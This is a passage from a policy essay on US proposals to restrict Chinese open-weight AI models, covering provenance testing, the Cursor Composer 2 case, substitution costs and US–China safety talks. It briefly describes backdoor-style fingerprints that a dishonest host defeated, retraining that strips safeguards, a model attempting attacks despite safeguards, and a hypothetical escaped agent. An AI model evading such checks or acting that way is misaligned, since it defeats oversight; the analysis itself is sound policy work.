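Officials returned to the idea in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Some of the officials who had opposed restrictions had left by then, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity Listings would be "on the table". The Decoder, summarising a New York Times report, says officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The effect of such a bar would depend on its wording, because a cloud company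 can host free weights without doing business with the developer.

American AI companies disagreed. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic warned about the Chinese models and said they wanted a level playing field, a Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS. Others in Silicon Valley thought American companies should compete and build better open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The closed laboratories' position would bring them customers, but their critics have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, argued that people should use excellent open models, according to Just Security, and start-ups that run Kimi want to keep their costs down.

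Uren opposed an outright ban because the models are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware, and had proved useful to defenders. Uren also reported that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted the administration's main complaint, writing that copying could not explain Kimi K3's performance. If Ball is right, punishing Moonshot for copying would do less to slow the company down than officials hoped.

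The administration soon decided to separate the two issues, condemning the copying while defending open models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). After protests from Silicon Valley, it turned to making American models more competitive, The Decoder reports. In August it left open models out of its framework for voluntary cooperation with AI developers, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes. The omission kept the government away from American open models but left Chinese ones to be addressed by some other measure.

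One person familiar with the discussions told Axios in July that a formal ban was unnecessary, because procurement rules, public pressure and the threat of an Entity Listing would have a "slower and more durable" effect. That is plausible for large, cautious companies. But this kind of pressure avoids most of the checks on a formal rule. Officials don't have to publish their evidence or say which use of a model worries them, and no judge reviews the result. A company could drop a safely hosted model because of concerns that apply only to the developer's app. Pressure is also easy to reverse, so a start-up that built its product on Qwen could not know whether the government would still tolerate the model a year later.

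### What the House committees recommended

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on 20 November. It proposes moderate measures despite its severe language. The chairmen had already written in July that a federal approach should combine stronger American open models with "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

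The report makes 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats and improving defences, penalising illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. According to Smalley, the specific proposals include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees also want to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

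Smalley's list does not include a ban on ordinary private use. The evidence supports this limited approach better than it supports the chairmen's comparison of Chinese models with Huawei, which implies a danger that would call for stronger measures. The proposed limits apply where the damage could be greatest and where the government has the clearest authority, while testing and record-keeping would help officials decide whether to do more. MacCarthy's proposed mandatory tests would go further in one respect, because they would also bind American developers.

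The recommendations also depend on one another. Companies such as DoorDash will keep using Chinese models as long as nothing else matches their quality and price, so the limits will be much cheaper to follow if an American alternative exists. A contractor can keep Chinese models out of its federal work only if it knows what is in the products it buys. Without the bill of materials, a company could sign a promise in good faith and unknowingly break it by using a coding assistant built on a Chinese model.

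## Enforcing a restriction on weights that are already public

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can switch the model off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

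A rule about what Americans may run needs chokepoints too. They become visible when one follows a model from publication to a finished product.

### From download to product

| Step | Whom a US rule could bind | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads the weights | Hugging Face, which is an American company | ModelScope, the model-sharing site that Alibaba runs in China |
| Others post copies elsewhere | American websites and cloud companies | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and copies already on company disks |
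| Someone compresses the model | Websites and hosts, if they check more than the file's fingerprint | A person who does it on a home computer |
| A company trains it further | That company and the cloud supplier it rents chips from | Companies abroad, and anyone with enough chips of their own |
| The company renames it | The company, through a duty to keep records | Companies that lie, or that never knew what they started from |
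| A product runs on it | The product's maker and its business customers | Most private use |

Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies are the easiest companies to regulate, and an order to them would stop most casual use. They could recognise an exact copy of Kimi K2.5 by its digital fingerprint. But compressing the model or training it even a little further changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches. The host then has to rely on what the uploader says about the model's origin.

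The strongest models are easier to restrict because of their size. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Running it takes a server with several expensive chips, which most companies rent from cloud providers. People can run small models without a cloud provider. These models fit on a laptop, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Rules for cloud providers would therefore work best on the most capable models, which officials have the most reason to restrict.

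Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

Whether the gaps in the table matter depends on whom the rule is meant to bind. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Peng is right about a ban meant to stop hackers. But a rule meant to keep a flawed model out of American hospitals has to bind legitimate American companies, and most of them obey the law once they know it applies to them. Many may not know, because they can't see which model is inside the products they buy.

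### How the origin of Composer 2 came out

Anysphere launched Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a server on their own machine and found the model's internal name in a request. The name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", as a post reproduced by the technology site KOCPC shows. Fynn suggested that Anysphere should at least have renamed the model.

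Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's. This is limited evidence, because anyone can build a new model around a published tokenizer. The models' sizes also matched. Anysphere's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time, and Luong describes Moonshot's K2 family as having about a trillion, with 32 billion active.

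Anysphere soon confirmed the link. Lee Robinson, a vice-president there, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Du had asked why Anysphere had not paid, but Moonshot's official account congratulated the Cursor team and said that they used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

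This would have been an easy case for an enforcement agency. Anysphere and Fireworks are both American companies with lawyers and records, and either could have answered a question about the model's origin in an afternoon. The public found out only because Anysphere had left the model's name in its traffic. A company that wanted to hide the base model could have changed that name in minutes.

### What a disclosure rule would have required

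The Trump administration has considered making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support.

Under such a rule, Anysphere would have had to name Kimi when it launched Composer 2. The AI bill of materials that the House committees recommend could give customers more detail. A useful entry for Composer 2 would list the base model and its version, the developer (Moonshot), the company that retrained it (Anysphere), and a host (Fireworks). A bank that used Cursor could then decide whether to allow its programmers to use the tool on its payment software. Officials would also have to decide whether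 the bank must put a notice on its own website, since its programmers use a Chinese-derived model too.

Airbnb's case shows why the entry should say who hosts the model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. A notice that said only "we use Chinese AI" would give customers the same warning about Airbnb as about an app that sends every message to servers in Hangzhou, China.

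Officials have also wrongly assumed that a model's developer receives data from copies that others run. When the House investigation began in April, Moolenaar said that Chinese AI companies could hand over "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). But Alibaba does not collect guest messages from a copy of Qwen that it does not run, and the committees' final report largely accepted this.

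A notice would also give little indication of how much a company relies on the models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). A year later Airbnb said that its AI work ran "overwhelmingly" on American models. Its practice may have changed, or it may have chosen a measure that made its reliance on Qwen look smaller.

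The government would also have to disclose its own use of foreign models. AsiaOne notes that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### Testing where a model came from

If officials suspect that a company has left something out of its records, they can test the model in several ways. The most reliable is to compare its weights with another model's. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that started from different ones stay measurably different even if they learn from the same text. In 2025 Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used this difference to test all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Their tests still worked even after one of the models had much further training. They also developed a version that handles weights someone has rearranged to hide the connection.

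But a tester needs both sets of weights for this, and Anysphere keeps Composer 2's weights private. An agency would need the legal power to demand them.

Testers who can only send questions to a product can compare its answers with those of the suspected original. Unrelated models also give some of the same answers, so the testers measure how often that happens too. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried this in 2025 on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the models their test identified as derivatives were correctly identified, and the test found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives. If only a few products in a market had a hidden Chinese base, a larger share of the identifications would be wrong. The test is also unlikely to be as accurate on Composer 2, which is about 260 times as big as the largest models they tested, which had 4 billion parameters. Anysphere also says it put far more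 computing into Composer 2 than Moonshot did.

A developer can also mark a model by training it to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question. This harmless backdoor can survive ordinary retraining. In 2025 Nasery and colleagues acted as a dishonest company hosting someone else's model, and defeated ten such schemes without making the model much less useful. The schemes also depend on the original developer. Moonshot might want to catch companies that break its licence, but it has no reason to help the US government find its customers.

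Distillation defeats most of these methods because it copies no weights. Comparing weights for the version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs would identify Meta's Llama but reveal nothing about R1. Similar answers are poor evidence too, because Chinese developers have allegedly trained on Claude's outputs. An American model that answered like Kimi might have learned from Kimi, or both might have learned from Claude.

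Some watermarks survive distillation. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that if a model's text carries a statistical watermark, a slight preference for certain words, testers can detect it in a second model trained on that text, even when watermarked text made up only 5% of the training data. But the software that runs the first model usually adds this watermark, so a company that runs its own copy of Qwen can leave it out.

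Testing is therefore more useful for checking a record than for replacing one. If Anysphere had to declare its base model under threat of a fine, an inspector could compare the weights of Kimi and Composer 2 to detect a false declaration. Without a declaration, the inspector would have to compare Composer 2 with every plausible base model, and would still probably miss distillation.

### How many generations a rule should count

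Suppose one company compresses Qwen, a second retrains the compressed version, a third merges the result with a Llama model, and a fourth puts the merged model in a hospital's scheduling software. A rule limited to direct derivatives of Qwen would cover only the first company's model. Extending the rule to two or three generations would not help much, because anyone could add a generation by making a trivial change and republishing the model.

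The United States once tried instead to measure how much a model had been changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote export rules for advanced AI models that exempted open-weight ones. A closed model built on open weights was also exempt unless its maker had added more training than a set threshold, which was 2.5 × 10²⁵ computing operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May, before companies had to comply, but the same test could be used to decide when a Chinese model has had enough added training to no longer count as Chinese.

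Composer 2 shows how awkward that would be. A common estimate of training effort multiplies six by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens and added about 15 trillion for K2.5, which gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

If that was a quarter of the total, Anysphere added three times as much, or about 1.8 × 10²⁵. That is 75% of the total, so Composer 2 easily passes the percentage test and by that test would count as a new, American model. But it falls short of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so under the rule as written it would still count as a descendant of Kimi. The estimate is rough, and only Anysphere and Moonshot have the real figures.

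The amount of training is also a poor guide to risk. A short round of training can strip out a model's safeguards, while backdoors have survived retraining meant to remove them. AsiaOne reports that the news and information company Thomson Reuters "substantially retrained" Qwen for accuracy and neutrality. Its tests of the finished model, not the number of training operations, would show whether the retraining worked.

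It makes more sense to treat recording a model's origins and restricting its use as separate steps. A bill of materials can list every known earlier model whose weights went into a new one, however distant, because adding a line takes a company very little work once its supplier has passed on a list. Distillation is harder to list in full because text from Chinese models is now all over the internet, but a company knows when it has deliberately trained a model on another's output. Whether the new model picks up slant or other behaviour this way depends largely on the training data. Any ban could then apply to a few sensitive uses, where an official would review the whole list and the test results.

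A ban on every model derived from a restricted one would be hard even to define. Luong counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026, and the site relies largely on uploaders to declare which models theirs were derived from.

### What the adoption figures measure

Many officials and journalists cite large numbers for the use of Chinese models. None of the published numbers measures the share of American companies' AI work done with Chinese models, and each has its own gaps.

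| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 41% of downloads in a year | Files that people and programs took from the leading model-sharing site | Programs download the same file repeatedly, and one download can serve millions of people |
| Over 100,000 Qwen derivatives | Versions on Hugging Face | Many may have hardly any users, and private versions like Airbnb's are missing |
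| The top three models on OpenRouter in October 2026 | Tokens sent through a marketplace that offers many models | Excludes self-hosting and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic |
| 25 model families at DoorDash | Families with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs | Covers one company |

The first figure comes from the House committees' report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). AsiaOne reports the OpenRouter ranking.

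The chairmen made a bolder claim in their April letter to Anysphere, writing that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. They did not explain how this was measured. The numbers closely match a 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which Chinese open models rose from about 1% of the tokens on OpenRouter's marketplace to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged about 13% over the year. If the chairmen's figure came from that study, it reflects the peak weeks on one marketplace rather than global AI use.

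The company records are the strongest evidence, but they show only that well-known American companies use Chinese models every day for important work. How many others do so is unknown, and a reporting duty would be the least burdensome way to find out before anyone estimates what a ban would cost.

### What substitutes cost

A company that had to give up a Chinese model would pay to switch, and would then pay more or get worse results for as long as it used the replacement. Switching should usually cost far less than removing equipment from cell towers did.

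In Luong's comparison for January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on the same index of ability. A start-up that spent $1 million a year on Kimi would have needed about $4 million for similar work on GPT-5.2. But AI prices fall quickly, and closed models are not the only alternative to Kimi.

American companies also publish weights, including Meta (Muse Glimmer), Nvidia (Nemotron) and the start-up Reflection AI (Beam). They had not caught up by the autumn, when Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

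Whether a weaker substitute is good enough depends on how much its failures matter. Suppose an American open-weight model failed 200 more coding tasks in every 1,000 than the Chinese model it replaced. If an engineer needed half an hour to fix each failure, every 1,000 tasks would take 100 extra hours of work, even if the substitute was just as cheap to run. For sorting support tickets, an occasional weaker answer may hardly matter. A ban would therefore hurt Airbnb much less than Anysphere, whose customers pay for its model's coding ability and can leave.

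Critics of a ban also worry about its effect on American developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans reduce the incentive to innovate, and cites the high tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices for Americans. The comparison is imperfect because several American companies give their weights away. A ban would not let those companies charge whatever they liked for the weights, but it might still let them improve their models more slowly.

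More than 230 companies and organisations have signed an industry letter defending open weights, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Companies that build on cheap models have an interest in keeping them legal, so the number of signatories shows how widely a ban would hurt, but not that the models are safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open-weight models, but he supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

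### Hosting, isolation and monitoring instead of a ban

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards channels that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. People would probably obey a national ban more than a workplace rule, because breaking a federal law is more serious. But a programmer running a small Qwen model on a laptop would have little risk of getting caught.

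The alternatives are easier to enforce because they depend less on knowing where a model came from. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no outside connection, or that an agent cannot send email, without knowing whether its model is derived from Kimi. These limits also protect the company if a supplier has concealed the model's origin. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. The Chinese military seems to value isolation too. IANS reports that one of its projects specifies a network with no internet connection for running four Chinese companies' models.

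A ban would add little to these measures for Airbnb's call summaries. The main remaining risk is that the model summarises badly, which Airbnb can check by comparing the summaries with the original calls.

Composer 2 is a harder case because it writes software and can run commands on customers' machines. Hosting it in the United States would not prevent flaws it might write into a bank's code. Monitoring its commands would catch some harmful actions, and code review would catch some flaws. A bank could reasonably decide that these checks are not enough for its payment system but still let its staff use Cursor to build an internal website.

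Officials who want to leave such choices to buyers need suppliers to be honest about what they sell, and a ban would discourage that honesty. At present Anysphere risks some embarrassment if it admits that a model comes from Moonshot. If the admission meant losing the product, the next company in its position would have a strong reason to hide the model's origin by renaming the file, and in many cases testers could not prove what it had done.

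## What restrictions do to international cooperation on AI safety

A ban gives companies a reason to hide where their models came from, and it could also give foreign developers a reason to hide their models' flaws. If Moonshot expects Washington to treat every flaw it admits as an argument for banning Kimi, it will probably admit fewer. That matters because a dangerous model can harm people in any country, which is why even rival governments have reasons to test models, warn each other about accidents and agree on limits.

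| Form of cooperation | What it needs | How a restriction could harm it | When a restriction would do little harm, or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Agreement on what to measure and how | Each side writes its own tests and rejects the other's results | Developers learn a foreign test if passing it gets them into the market |
| Access to models | Weights or a hosted service, and legal permission to use them | The developer withdraws access, or the law forbids testers to download | The law exempts research |
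| Incident reports | A shared definition, a contact on each side and some trust | Developers hide accidents that could justify a ban | The incident has nothing to do with a restricted product |
| Common risk limits | Agreement on what is too dangerous, and a way to check | Developers shut out of a market have less reason to accept its limits | Accepting the limits is the price of entry |
| Contact between scientists | Visas, money and permission to share work | A broad rule on "AI technology" covers joint safety research | The rule covers only buying and using products |

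### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were out

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could test the model before then because it was already available as a hosted service, but they note that the hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking skill is based on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

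According to Just Security, this was the first separate assessment of a Chinese model by the British institute. The two institutes belong to a network of ten governments that share testing methods. China is not a member. Just Security recommends that close partners in the network run joint assessments regularly and bring in others, such as India, Poland and Taiwan. That would help allies agree on restrictions, but they would be testing China's models without China's participation.

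An American ban with an exemption for research would not have stopped the Kimi K3 test. Sanctions on Moonshot could have stopped private American laboratories from paying for its API, but only until the weights were released. After that, anyone with enough computing power could test the model, whatever the state of relations with China. A Chinese limit on exporting weights would therefore hinder foreign testing more than an American limit on using them.

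### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and simulated practice tasks for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. Safety officials in both countries might want every developer to do the same. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a company test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions.

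The older Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

Clever wording cannot bring out a skill the model never learned, which gives removing the material one advantage over training a model to refuse, though someone with enough hacking data and computing power could still teach the model that skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures when the company announced them. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders can now test the 81%, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the 90.5%.

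It is unclear why Moonshot did this. American officials had been threatening sanctions since July, and the joint test had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The South Korean bank breaches had just shown what criminals could do with Chinese models. InternetUA reports that, about a week before the announcement, China also proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and to restrict exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. A US ban would remove Moonshot's motive if it acted to protect its American business, but would make little difference if it acted because of Beijing.

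Moonshot says it does not want to release open weights that push the frontier of what AI can do in cyberattacks. That frontier moves, and if it includes closed models, every stronger model from Anthropic or OpenAI raises the level of hacking skill that Moonshot is willing to publish. A shared limit would work better if it were fixed, for example at the ability to break into a defended company network without human help.

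### The Paris Call and the value of a longer delay

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the most recent attempt at common commitments. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

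Restrictions on Chinese models do little to explain why neither the United States nor China signed. The Trump administration objects to global AI rules in general, so lifting every restriction on DeepSeek would not have changed its position. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi Jinping has called for shared rules and technical standards, yet China did not sign either.

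Governments might find it easier to agree on a delay than on a ceiling. Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models when such a head start is useful. The partners have to put protections in place before the weights come out, and before attackers get a comparable model some other way. If the partners do this at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance that the partners finish in time is

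*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Commey's baseline for *λ* is 0.95, so well-resourced attackers need a little over a year on average. If the partners need a month on average (*μ* = 12), a two-week window gives them a 36% chance of finishing in time, and a six-week window gives them 72%. These rates are assumptions, but they show why a few more weeks could matter.

A developer that waits six weeks to release a model while its rivals wait two may lose customers, so each has a reason to wait only if the others do. An agreement between the United States and China could solve that problem. A ban on Chinese models would give Chinese developers less to lose by refusing such an agreement, though it would not prevent one.

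### What the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that Washington would also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

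Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

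The next session was due in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. As of early December, no public account of that session had appeared. Gilad Abiri still described developers' duties before release as the next subject worth discussing in a 24 November opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

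Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said this covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major military actions", which would cover much less. China's account includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The promise builds on one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

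These talks survived several hostile measures. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first session, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. The essay *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), published by Huxiu, points out that Chinese officials still took part. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which also went ahead. So restrictions do not automatically end talks, but none of these measures banned Chinese models, and the talks had produced little that either side would lose by walking out.

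Diplomacy can also influence restrictions, as when the administration held off putting DeepSeek on the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing. People who see Chinese models as a serious threat may consider that a drawback of the talks.

### Words, incidents and unofficial contacts

Some obstacles to cooperation have little to do with restrictions. *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), an article by the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, notes that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The article says American participants worry more about AI causing a catastrophe for humanity, while Chinese participants worry more about specific harms in everyday use. If Washington banned Qwen in the name of AI security, Chinese officials might find it harder to believe that American proposals on AI safety had a different purpose from the ban.

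Unofficial meetings between researchers and former officials can clear up some of this. The founders of AI Safety Connect, a group that works with researchers in both countries, told CCTV News that they had long pushed for an incident channel before the governments adopted the idea. They are now discussing how the two countries' laboratories could report incidents to each other and to their own governments. A procurement rule would not interfere with those meetings. Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, which would have prohibited AI research with Chinese institutions, might have prevented much of the joint work that could follow from them.

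For a channel to be useful, governments need to agree on how to use it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, suggests that the governments settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side stays silent. The last point is the hardest, because a developer that reports an escaped agent may be giving its rival's government the best available argument for a ban. Officials could make developers less afraid to report by promising not to base a restriction on a voluntary report alone, though they would have to keep the right to act on the danger itself.

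A ban on models would not matter in some incidents. The Huxiu essay relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. A working communication channel might prevent a clash in such a case, whether or not American companies could download Kimi.

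### What earlier disputes suggest

Restrictions can damage cooperation by accident, as happened with Huawei. After the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical details with Huawei's engineers in the international bodies that write telecoms standards. Some held back, which weakened American influence in those bodies. In June 2020 Commerce changed the rule to let them take part. The listing also delayed testing tools at the British centre that inspected Huawei's products. An exemption for standards work and safety testing from the start could have prevented both problems.

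China has also retaliated, often in a different industry. In 2023, some months after the United States restricted chip exports, Chinese regulators told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron, citing security risks. In 2025 China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to other countries as well as the United States (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). If Washington banned Chinese models, China's response might therefore hurt carmakers or chipmakers more than AI companies.

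Chinese experts quoted in Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026) go further and warn that a comprehensive blockade would effectively sever technological ties between the United States and China. Zhang writes for Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper that has a strong incentive to make a ban sound harmful. The two countries kept trading and talking through the disputes over Huawei, chips and TikTok, so a complete break seems unlikely.

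The best evidence that restrictions can create bargaining power comes from accounting. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors fully examine the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges after three years without inspections. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced it had complete access for the first time.

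South Korea had a smaller success with DeepSeek, which stopped sending prompts to a ByteDance cloud service before it resumed downloads there.

In both cases, the regulator asked for something the other side could deliver and the regulator could verify. Companies that complied kept or regained their place in the market. A ban based on Chinese law leaves no room for such a bargain, because DeepSeek cannot change the law. American officials who want leverage over Moonshot would have to say which tests Kimi must pass and accept the result if it passes. They also have less leverage over a company that gives its weights away than over one that needs American investors.

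Z.ai's behaviour is some evidence against the fear that excluded developers will stop caring about safety. It had been on the Entity List for more than a year and a half when it held back GLM-5.3 for security testing. But the listing never stopped Americans from using its models, so Z.ai still had American users to reassure.

### Beijing's own restrictions

China already keeps out most foreign AI services. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, and its 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators block foreign services that break Chinese rules. The leading American AI companies also refuse to serve customers in China. Supporters of a ban on DeepSeek's app can fairly say that the ban would only match what China does.

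The reciprocity argument is weaker for weights. Chinese developers have openly built on American weights, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Meta's Llama. An American ban on downloading Chinese weights would be stricter than China's practice.

Beijing may also restrict its own exports. In July, Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering limits that would include open-weight models, and doubted that the Chinese government would stay comfortable with companies publishing ever more capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The October proposal is narrower, covering malware and tools for finding flaws. It is unclear whether the proposal would apply to a general model that can write malware and find flaws.

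A Chinese export limit could keep a dangerous new model away from criminals everywhere, which an American ban cannot do. It would also deprive hospitals, start-ups and safety researchers of new models. American officials would have to decide whether to welcome such a limit as a safety measure or condemn it as the supply cut-off that the House committees warned about, though it could be both.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

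Most governments cannot build a leading model and must choose whose to rely on. The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models in June. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses.

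For these countries, an open-weight model is partly insurance against Washington cutting off their access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping open-weight models available, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and domestic capacity to run models. They also warn that Beijing could stop the supply of Chinese models and that Washington could press its allies to stop using them.

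Losing access to a model can hurt defenders more than attackers. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year of being denied a model, while ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. Making the model public at that point would help defenders more, if both could use it equally well. Commey stresses that this does not settle whether to release a model, because publication also helps petty criminals who would otherwise have nothing comparable. Still, a British hospital that loses an American model and is barred from using a Chinese one is worse off than a state-backed hacker who can get either.

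The United States would have a stronger case for asking allies to avoid Chinese models if it promised not to cut them off from American ones at short notice. Without that promise, it is asking them to give up the models they could fall back on if it did. Gomes expects restrictions to push demand towards suppliers that Western rules don't cover, which would leave Western governments with less say over how people use AI in the countries that switch. States with a specific reason to fear China, such as Taiwan, may still prefer the risk of depending on the United States.

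### If every state applied the same rule

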